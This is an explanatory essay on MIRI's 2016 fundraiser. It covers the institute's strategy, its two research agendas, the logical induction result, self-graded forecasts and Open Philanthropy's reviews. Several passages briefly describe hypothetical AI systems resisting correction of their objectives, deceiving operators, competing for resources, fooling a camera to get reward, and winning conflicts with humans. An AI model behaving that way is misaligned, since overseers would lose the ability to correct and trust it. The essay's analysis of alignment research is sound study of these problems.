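# MIRI's 2016 Fundraiser Post: Its Strategy, Research Agendas and Case for Funding

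## What the post asked for and why

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. In 2016 it worked mainly on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. The problem arises because people have to give a machine a stated objective, which seldom covers everything they care about. For example, a system designed to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by deleting names. People can notice and fix this kind of fault in a weak system, but MIRI's researchers were thinking about systems smarter than the people who would have to fix them.

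MIRI began with a nearly opposite aim, as Malo Bourgon, its later chief executive, recounted in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in the risks of AI and in better reasoning generally.

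MIRI turned to technical research in 2013, when it also took its new name. It announced that it would cut back public outreach and concentrate on mathematics (MIRI, 2013). Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing outreach on the same subject, and MIRI could not match their prestige. MIRI thought it had an advantage in mathematics, and a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its posting.

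Nate Soares, who wrote the 2016 appeal, became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. That month he introduced himself in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to choose charities and careers by how much good they do. Many of MIRI's likely donors read the forum.

### The request

MIRI (2016) published the appeal on 16 September and ran the drive until 31 October. It planned only one drive for 2016, after holding two in 2015, in summer and winter. Soares set a basic target of $750,000, a "growth" target of $1 million and a "stretch" target of $1.25 million. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) had reported $631,957 from 263 donors, MIRI's largest drive up to then. Even the basic target was higher than any single drive had reached, though lower than the $960,000 raised by the two 2015 drives together.

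Soares opened with recent developments, several of them other people's work. Researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI had published "Concrete problems in AI safety", a set of research directions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and three co-authors had proposed a framework in which a machine learns what a person values. With some support from MIRI, a researcher at Google DeepMind and another at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written about AI systems that people can safely interrupt. MIRI's own news included a three-week series of talks and workshops, a new research agenda on machine learning, and a paper on logical induction, a method for giving unproved mathematical claims reasonable probabilities. It also included a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and a $300,000 gift.

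MIRI then made the case for its work in a section on the strategic landscape, followed by its plans. It employed seven technical researchers and wanted between 13 and 17, at which point it would probably stop growing. It planned to split its research time equally between the new machine learning agenda and its older agent foundations agenda, on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making. The post ended with the fundraising targets. Money above the basic target would let MIRI take more chances in hiring, pay a larger pool of outside researchers for early work and spend more time on academic outreach.

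### The argument and the hopeful scenario

Humans alter their surroundings to suit themselves far better than other species do, which Soares attributed mainly to intelligence, meaning the ability to reason, plan, accumulate scientific knowledge and invent things. AI could automate those abilities and eventually surpass people at them, so it could have an unusually large effect on the world. Aligning such a system is a separate task from building it. Alignment involves hard technical problems, most of which had received little scholarly attention, and MIRI would work on the parts that were "a poor fit for mainstream industry and academic groups".

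Soares then sketched how things might go well, in four stages:

- In the short term, a research community forms, works out what the problems are and builds formal tools for them. AI researchers reach a minimal consensus on good practice and treat AI's long-run effects on society as a normal topic. They adopt a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail before trusting it. They also work on error tolerance (limiting the harm when a design or objective is wrong) and value specification (getting a system's objective close to what people want).
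- In the medium term, researchers get a clearer idea of what smarter-than-human systems will look like, and they coordinate more closely to discourage a race.
- In the long term, projects equipped with AI use it to avert major AI accidents and misuse. For this they need a weak version of alignment, good enough for limited systems.
- In the very long term, researchers solve the "full" problem for highly capable, highly autonomous systems. Ideally they can wait for science and institutions to mature before locking in any design choice.

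The long-term stage comes from Dewey's (2015) *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*. A fast takeoff is a rapid climb in an AI system's abilities, and Dewey supposed that at some point every AI project would carry some chance of a fatal takeoff. If each project carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a risk of 1% each, the chance of survival is about 37% after 100 projects and 5% after 300. No fixed level of care is enough if the projects keep coming, so something has to end the period of risk. Dewey found four kinds of strategy that plausibly could: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses AI as a tool, or some other decisive technological advantage. Soares built his scenario on the project that uses AI as a tool.

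This explains why the weak solution comes before the full one. A limited system only has to do a few jobs safely, enough to prevent accidents and misuse elsewhere, which would give people time to work on the full solution. A fully autonomous system has to be right about nearly everything, including what people would want in circumstances nobody has thought about. MIRI (2017) gave more of the reasoning in its next fundraiser, arguing that people who make irreversible decisions about the far future under time pressure will probably make them badly, and that each added capability makes a system harder to align.

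Some readers thought the 2017 version allowed developers to do little safety work on a weak system. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* replied that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer for safety and keep the system's abilities to a minimum. It also explained that the sequence described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan for MIRI to build advanced AI itself. The same is true of the 2016 sketch, so donors were funding ideas that other people might use later.

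MIRI had also changed its mind about the order of the stages. In 2013 it had described a self-improving AI with humane values as a promising way to reduce all catastrophic risks, with no limited system before it. A commenter on the clarifications complained that MIRI had never explained the switch. The complaint seems fair, because in its 2017 fundraiser MIRI gave reasons for the new order but didn't explain what had been wrong with the old one.

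MIRI later moved to a different item on Dewey's list. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* records that in 2023 MIRI began to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost much of their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Even in 2016, a donor could have seen that the scenario depended on researchers finishing the weak solution before somebody built a system that needed it.

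Soares called the scenario "a vague sketch". He noted that "short term" and "long term" were relative and that different forecasts could warrant very different policies, and added that MIRI also gave priority to research that would help in less optimistic scenarios. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader quoted that last remark, said they had seen no such research and asked for examples. Soares replied that nothing very public existed yet and that MIRI's public output lagged behind its private research. Jessica Taylor, who led the machine learning agenda, agreed that there was little, but pointed to her own programme. It assumed, fairly pessimistically, that there was little time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) and that the technology would be not much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

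Her answer was useful because it showed that about half of MIRI's planned research was a hedge against the hopeful scenario failing, which a donor could not have learned from the post. For the other half, donors had only MIRI's assertion that the research would be useful across many scenarios.

### The August and October versions

In the strategy update that MIRI (2016) published in early August, Soares ranked three priorities: technical progress on the problems MIRI had identified, then a larger team, then stronger ties with other researchers. He wrote that nearly everything else MIRI did served to produce more good alignment research, at MIRI or elsewhere. The fundraiser was mainly meant to pay for the larger team, and its value to a donor depended on the technical progress that team would make. In August Soares had also graded MIRI's progress in each research area against his own expectations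 and reported that progress on error tolerance had fallen short, but he left the grades out of the September fundraiser post.

The longer October version was for the Effective Altruism Forum, and in it Soares supplied something the September post lacks. In September he said that aligning AI is hard and important, but hardly explained why an AI system with slightly wrong objectives would be dangerous. The October version has four premises:

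1. The objectives people give to advanced AI systems probably won't match what they really want, because nobody can write down every detail of human values and designers will have to use approximations.
2. A system whose objectives leave part of this out will probably end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with what people want.
3. AI systems can become so much more intelligent than humans that they would probably win any such conflict.
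4. Nobody can predict well when this will happen. It could be 15 years away or 150, and progress will probably speed up near human level, leaving little time to change research directions.

Soares concluded that alignment research should start early, "if we can find relevant research problems to study". The condition matters because the premises could all be true even if nobody yet knew what research would be useful.

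Soares also explained why MIRI did its kind of research, in terms that *MIRI AMA plus updates* (2016) singled out as new. He pictured all possible smarter-than-human AI systems as a very large and varied space. "Alignable" designs, which people could in practice bring into line with their aims, take up a small region of it, and designs that are actually aligned take up an even smaller one. Soares thought the most important thing one more researcher could do was to help make sure that the first generally intelligent systems were alignable. He thought they were unlikely to be unless researchers understood in a principled way how their systems reason. He left the step from alignable to aligned mostly to the wider field, which he thought was better suited to it, though he did not consider that step necessarily easier or less important.

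The October version states a disagreement that is easy to miss in the September version. MIRI was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without methods more principled than those of machine learning at the time. Someone who thought engineers could align systems built with existing methods by testing and correcting them along the way could accept all four premises and still see little use in half of MIRI's programme. Soares admitted that MIRI had not yet written up most of the thinking behind its approach.

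### What a donor had to believe already

The opening claim about intelligence is the easiest to grant, partly because Soares defined the word so broadly. But his definition covers accumulating scientific knowledge, which took many people centuries, so human success does not by itself establish that one very intelligent machine would gain comparable power. That conclusion requires the October premise about winning conflicts. Soares did not set out the argument for that premise in the post, but cited a piece of his own and one by another writer. The claim that AI may surpass people was hedged in September (AI "has the potential" to do so) and did not depend on when this might happen.

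The argument from neglect is weakened by Soares's list of developments, which is evidence that good people in industry and universities had started on alignment. In August he had described the subject as going "(relatively) mainstream". He claimed more narrowly that the most long-term and poorly understood parts would go almost entirely neglected without MIRI. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), a public question session on 12 October, he described the strategy as "do research that we think others won't do". A questioner asked why, in that case, MIRI was moving into machine learning, of all fields. MIRI answered that its particular topics were quite neglected at the time, though others might well have reached some of them later. It added that if AGI came soon, less safety research would exist in total, so work aimed at that case was worth more.

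Staff in the same session also said what would change their minds. One would give up on MIRI if its research were not strong and its influence on industry and universities were no greater than it was at the time. Another would consider MIRI less important if they learned that outsiders would fill the gaps by default. A donor could have used these as tests in later years.

Researchers sometimes also neglect a problem because they judge that solving it would not help, and nothing in the post rules this out for agent foundations. The claim of neglect is also in some tension with MIRI's reasoning in 2013, when it chose mathematics partly because academics would take it up readily. Both can be true, since mathematicians may enjoy working on a problem they would never have posed, but by 2016 a donor could reasonably ask how many had taken up MIRI's problems.

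In the October session, Soares said that MIRI's odds of ensuring that the first AGI designs would be easy to align were not "stellar", though higher than 1%. At those odds, a donation made sense only to someone who thought that the stakes were enormous and that MIRI had a real effect on them.

*Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* made a case for giving that did not depend on confidence in MIRI's whole programme. The donor was not convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, was what AI safety needed, and so wanted the field to pursue several at once. On that view, MIRI was worth funding if it was doing competent work on an approach that few others were pursuing.

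MIRI's competence was the hard part to check, because few people are well placed to judge work that suits neither universities nor companies. When somebody in the October session asked how a person with only college mathematics should evaluate MIRI, the advice was to "look for lots of separate lines of indirect evidence". For a donor in the autumn of 2016, that meant finding out whether the research was good, what qualified outsiders thought of it, and whether MIRI needed the money.

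## Judging the research the money would pay for

In September 2016 a donor could read both of MIRI's research agendas, its new paper on logical induction and Soares's forecasts for the year. The older agenda was harder to connect with the safety of real machines.

### The agent foundations agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to build a system that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the system helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They looked for problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that people could not safely leave to an AI system later. They settled on six areas:

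- Realistic world-models: a robot has to know that it is part of the world it is predicting, or it might melt down its own processor for the metal.
- Decision theory: when two copies of one program must each decide whether to cooperate or betray the other, each should take into account that the other will choose as it does.
- Logical uncertainty: a reasoner needs a probability for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" before it has had time to calculate the digit.
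- Vingean reflection: a program that designs a smarter successor can't predict the successor's every move, so it needs some general reason to trust it.
- Error tolerance: programmers who find a mistake in a system's objective will want to change it, and the system should let them, although the change works against its present objective.
- Value specification: a system that learns what people want by watching them could conclude that they want only pleasure, and drug them.

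Most of this work concerns idealised reasoners with far more computing power than anyone will have. MIRI (2015) explained why with a thought experiment. Even with a computer the size of Jupiter and a goal as simple as filling the universe with as much diamond as possible, nobody would know what program to run. More computing power would not help, so the gap must be in people's understanding. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, wrote that MIRI mostly chose its problems by imagining how to design an aligned system on such a computer and noting the obstacles its researchers could not overcome even in principle.

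Soares and Fallenstein compared the task with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea of it to explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence.

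The agenda uses a lot of formal logic because Soares thought it was the best tool available for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He wanted a theory of how to reason about such claims when there is no time to check them. He did not expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He answered the objection that real systems will rely on rules of thumb by saying that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if the method it approximates wouldn't work.

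The argument makes a stronger case that something is missing than that engineers will need it. People mostly manage to trust their own reasoning without a theory of self-reference, as Soares agreed. He thought he differed from Open Philanthropy's advisers mainly on how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and on how far basic research can change which kind of advanced AI comes first. He found it very difficult to convey the mathematical intuitions behind the choice of particular problems, so a donor could follow the general case but had to take that choice largely on trust.

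### Logical induction

MIRI's main result of 2016 was in logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory cannot handle. Under that theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Every true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of every distant digit of π as it is of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one, explained as a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The share's price on day *n* is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence that day, so 50 cents means 50%. A slow process of proof adds theorems to a list. Traders, which are programs, see the prices and buy or sell. The time each trader takes to choose its trades on day *n* can grow no faster than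 some fixed power of *n*.

Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose a market trades claims that more and more distant digits of π are 7s, and no efficient method predicts those digits. About one claim in ten is true. If the market kept pricing new claims at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each and pay out $1 on a tenth of them, or 10 cents a share on average. After 1,000 settled sales the trader would be about $50 ahead, and the profit would keep growing. The trader could limit possible losses by waiting for earlier claims to settle before selling many more shares. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader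 could make the same profit by buying. Any lasting deviation from 10 cents would give some trader an unlimited gain, so in a logical inductor the price of new claims must approach 10 cents. Once the proof process reaches a particular digit, the price of the claim about it moves toward $1 or zero.

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm can find prices at which any one trader would not trade, because each trader's orders must vary smoothly with the prices. One example is the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would trade at every price. If the trader instead has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither. The algorithm merges the traders into one, includes more of them each day, and sets prices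 that the merged trader cannot exploit.

The paper lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. The algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper proves that ten more follow. Getting so much from one condition is a good sign that the condition is natural. One of the ten is a form of self-trust. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author, explained in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* that a logical inductor in effect believes that if its future self is confident of a claim, the claim is probably true. A system that proved the stronger statement that everything its future self proves is true would be inconsistent.

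The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the paper gives only poor bounds on how long that takes. On any particular day the prices could be absurd. The algorithm also uses its computing power inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to work on. The authors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Soares was also modest about logical induction. He said in the October question session that it was one step and would not by itself help anyone align an AI system. But it did meet a test he had set in 2015, when he named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He counted logical induction as serious progress on two, perhaps three. For a donor, this was the best evidence that MIRI's researchers could solve the problems they set themselves, whether or not those were the right problems for safety.

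### The machine learning agenda

Taylor's programme assumed that highly capable AI systems will be "qualitatively similar to present-day machine learning systems", as MIRI put it in August 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) required a safety method to keep working as the system became more capable, so the method could not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

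They proposed eight problems. Three would help people supervise a system:

- inductive ambiguity identification, or noticing when the training examples don't settle a new case
- robust human imitation
- informed oversight, or training a system to help its overseer judge its work

The paper illustrates inductive ambiguity with an old story in which the army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the network learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A better system would have detected that its training photographs showed no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked for clarification.

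The fourth problem, generalizable environmental goals, is to make a system pursue a result in the world, such as a sandwich in the room, even when it could get the same reward by fooling its camera. Conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimisation would limit the damage from a badly stated goal. The last problem, averting instrumental incentives, is to remove a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

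Research on conservative concepts addresses the problem of systems meeting goals in odd ways. Suppose engineers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, it may make an extremely small screwdriver, because that is cheaper and still fits the rule. If it learns the narrowest rule, it will accept only exact copies of the 10,000 examples and report that it cannot make any more. The engineers want a rule between these two, so that the system makes a fairly ordinary screwdriver.

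Training a classifier and asking for the object it is most confident about doesn't achieve this, because classifiers are often confident about objects unlike anything in their training data. Taylor and her co-authors suggested combining methods that identify an object's important features with methods that detect anomalies, but doubted that this would remove every odd case. They were also unsure whether "conservative concept" was a well-defined category.

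Mild optimisation is about how hard a system pursues its goal. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can get to become slightly more certain that it has made 1,000. Letting it stop at a plan that is good enough, say one with a 99.9% chance of success, can fail because the first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would also meet that threshold.

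Taylor had proposed a "quantilizer" in 2015. It starts from some ordinary range of actions, ranks them by how likely they are to succeed, and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the original range, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of picking at random from the whole range. The range is hard to choose because it has to be safe enough that a hundredfold increase in harm is tolerable, yet include enough effective actions that the top 1% will accomplish the task.

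These problems are much easier to connect with safety than those in agent foundations, and some of them suggest experiments. The paper proposed building video games with deliberate glitches, to find learning methods that score well without using the glitches. But the agenda overlapped a fair amount with "Concrete problems in AI safety", the list from Google Brain and OpenAI, so MIRI had a weaker claim here to be doing work that others would not do. The programme was to take about half of MIRI's research effort. Soares expected it to make modest progress in 2016 and said big breakthroughs were harder to predict in such new work.

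### Forecasts and grades

Donors could check Soares's forecasts, which he made early in 2016 and MIRI published in August. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) put them on a five-point scale beside MIRI's own grades for 2016 and new forecasts for 2017. On this scale, 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable.

| Research area | Forecast for 2016 | MIRI's grade for 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
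|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The new agenda was mainly meant to advance error tolerance and value specification, and both fell short. Error tolerance had also scored 1 against a forecast of 3 in 2015, so a donor who read the August post had some reason to doubt the forecast. The good grades came largely from one result, logical induction. It accounted for most of the 5 in logical uncertainty, and its self-trust property accounted for most of the 4 in Vingean reflection, an area MIRI had planned to put aside for the year. MIRI graded each area by its largest result, so one strong paper could raise two scores.

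In its review of the year, MIRI (2017) gave two reasons for the shortfall. Work on the new problems was still very preliminary, and staff had spent less time on research in the second half of 2016 than planned, partly because they were writing up results and proposals. The second reason doesn't explain much on its own, since the logical induction paper also took a lot of writing. The first is more convincing, but it means MIRI had promised half its effort to these problems before finding out how tractable they were, which MIRI said "remains to be seen".

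MIRI graded itself, and nobody outside checked the grades. The low grades are fairly believable, because MIRI published them for the programme it had just asked donors to support. The high grades need more caution, because MIRI already had the logical uncertainty result it was about to announce when the forecasts appeared in August. The successful forecast of a 5 was therefore not much of a public test. Soares promised to publish his forecasts early in the year from 2017 on.

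### What became of the two agendas

For agent foundations, MIRI also aimed to have a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020. AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It considers every computable environment it might be in and favours the simpler ones, giving an environment with a description *ℓ* bits long a starting weight of about 2^(−*ℓ*). It drops the environments that don't match what it observes, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. Yudkowsky (2015) compared it to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics lesson, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding harder cases.

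AIXI needs unlimited computing power and is separate from the world it acts on. It receives observations and sends out actions, but it cannot consider that its own hardware is part of the environment. A "naturalized" version would reason from inside the world. Soares and Fallenstein had asked what such an agent should count as a possible world, how it should weigh the simpler ones, and how anyone should score its performance.

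MIRI did not reach the goal. It lowered its forecast for this area from 5 to 2 in 2017 and saw only a low chance of a large insight. Its researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant surveyed the subject in 2018 under the name "embedded agency" and were still mostly describing open problems.

The machine learning agenda ended sooner. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of its four authors, left MIRI in 2017, and a third, Andrew Critch, moved to a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI did little more work on the agenda, so donors who gave in 2016 because of it got about a year of that research.

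In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. It also said it would explore new research directions without publishing the work, at least through late 2017. MIRI feared that some results might speed up AGI and leave less time for alignment, and it wanted to spare researchers from weighing that danger each time they found something. In November 2018 it made non-disclosure the default for new results, so donors could no longer judge most of the new research by reading it.

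In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme it began in 2017 had mostly failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Outsiders could not check this assessment either, though a charity has little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI ranked policy first, public communication second and research third. In mid-2024 its agent foundations researchers left to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. In 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI. That year MIRI's technical governance team also drafted an agreement that governments could use to bring about such a halt.

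## Reading the outside reviews of that research

In September 2016, donors could find an independent opinion of MIRI's research, but not in the fundraiser post. In the post, MIRI listed its $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy among its major developments and said the grant had a strong chance of renewal, but did not mention that Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about the research.

MIRI had been more open ten days earlier. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, it wrote that the money "isn't a full endorsement", described the reviews as "generally negative" and linked to most of them. Soares also mentioned the disagreements in the October version of the appeal, so the omission mattered most to people who read only the September version. But donors would also have wanted to know that Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year and decided against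 it, and that it had compared the work it reviewed to the output of an unsupervised graduate student. Neither the announcement nor the October version included these facts.

### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, because few people outside MIRI had the right background. It asked for some of MIRI's best recent results, with a preference for work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. MIRI sent five, all from the agent foundations agenda:

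- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", on software that can reason about its own proofs
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft that treats approximation algorithms in terms of probability
- "Inductive Coherence", on giving mathematical claims probabilities that respect the logical relations between them
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish
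- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, all AI researchers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, whose essay on long-term strategies Soares had used in the fundraiser post, now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. He spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

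No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and reviewed it, but Open Philanthropy remained unsure how good the result was. MIRI's strongest work therefore had little influence on the 2016 decision.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers estimated that an intelligent graduate student might match the five submitted results in one to three years without a supervisor, and would be substantially more productive with one. This estimate did not cover the rest of MIRI's work. The review also left out the machine learning agenda, on which MIRI had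 done very little work, so it covered only about half of what donors would be paying for.

The individual reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) were more varied than the summary. The theorem-prover paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", did best. It considers a program that must prove its next version is safe before installing it. The program can't trust every proof its successor might make in the same logic without inconsistency, so the paper uses a tower of logics, each slightly weaker than the one above. A program that starts with *n* levels can check a successor with *n* − 1 levels, and so on. The external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and thought that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. But nobody had tried the method on real self-updating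 software.

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". They expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, in which case the problem would matter little in practice. So a donor could not treat praise for MIRI's mathematics as support for its theory of what would make AI safe.

"Asymptotic Convergence" received the worst reviews. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main result and could not confirm the result, though they suspected the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the work in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The other external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy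 Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor supplied the missing steps, and MIRI updated the paper.

Reviewers also complained that the algorithms were useless in practice. One pointed out that "Asymptotic Convergence" assumes unlimited computing power to study a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. Another noted that the running time of the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" grows doubly exponentially. Soares replied to the second complaint that no computer can run the existing ideals of reasoning at all, so an algorithm that could run in principle was progress. This is a fair defence of the paper as theory, but it does not resolve an adviser's question about whether a system with a fixed amount of computing power would behave sensibly.

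Soares conceded that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" describes a way to assign probabilities that respects logical relations, so two claims that exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" describes a way to learn from patterns, such as how often a given digit has appeared in π. MIRI learned from the two papers together that the simplest method for each task interferes with the other, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard each result was to prove, while MIRI cared more about having found this conflict.

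### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers with $1.5 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy declined to give that much, mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations, but it thought it could make a case for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for choosing $500,000. It was unsure of its verdict, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to draw more people into the field and to notice ways in which standard approaches could fail. MIRI's new machine learning agenda might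 turn out better than the old one. MIRI's senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

It had worries beyond the research. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. Apart from Taylor, MIRI's staff also had very little hands-on experience of machine learning, the subject of its new agenda.

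Most of the reasons for the grant were about MIRI's people, its past influence and the chance that the reviewers were wrong. A donor who agreed with those reasons could reasonably give too, but the grant was not evidence that the research was good.

### Soares's predictions

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the external reviewers' opinions, with the warning that he hadn't thought very hard about them:

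| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was excited |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both thought it added little; one found gaps in the proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Its one external reviewer praised it highly |

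If each paper gets a single verdict, the "good" column adds up to 0.63 expected successes, and there was one clear success. Four papers are too few to judge his forecasting by, but the overall results were close to what he expected. His clearest mistake was about correctness. He had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him, and that he would be "quite surprised" if anybody called the result of "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. The reviewer found the proof inadequate, but stopped short of calling the result incorrect.

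MIRI had also predicted that unless reviewers had far more time to discuss the work, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. Suppose a donor thought the research had a 50% chance of being good, and that poor reviews were 60% likely if it was good and 90% likely if it was not. After poor reviews, the donor should lower the 50% to 40%. If poor reviews were equally likely in both cases, the donor should stay at 50%.

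But MIRI obviously stood to benefit from that argument, and the theorem-prover paper is evidence against its strongest version. An outsider understood the paper and recognised its quality even though its subject was obscure.

### The choice of papers and Gregory Lewis's criticism

On the Effective Altruism Forum in October, Gregory Lewis argued that the review was more damaging than MIRI seemed to think. He could accept some doubt about the agenda's relevance, since it made sense for the field to try several approaches. He was more worried that reviewers had found the work itself unimpressive. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers, but he could not understand why MIRI had submitted weak ones to a funder judging its technical ability.

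Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, replied that Open Philanthropy had left out the one submitted paper that MIRI had written with academic publication in mind. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" had been accepted by a leading AI conference. The problem arises when players in a game learn to predict one another. For the learning to work, each player must give some probability to the strategies the others use, but those strategies include predictions about the first player. The paper describes a large class of strategies that meets this condition. Soares had given it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from external reviewers, higher than he gave any of the papers they reviewed.

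Soares told Lewis that Open Philanthropy had excluded the paper because it did not meet other criteria. He didn't say which, but Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid Christiano's earlier collaborations with MIRI, and the paper built on one of them. Soares called the matter an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers themselves were weak evidence of the quality of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was discounting only the external reviews, and went on to give weight to their own advisers' opinions of the papers.

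This explains the selection fairly well, but Lewis also objected that Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI before, and that Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. If even they could not see its value, Lewis thought, the more likely explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. Blaming a lack of understanding, in Lewis's view, made MIRI sound more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

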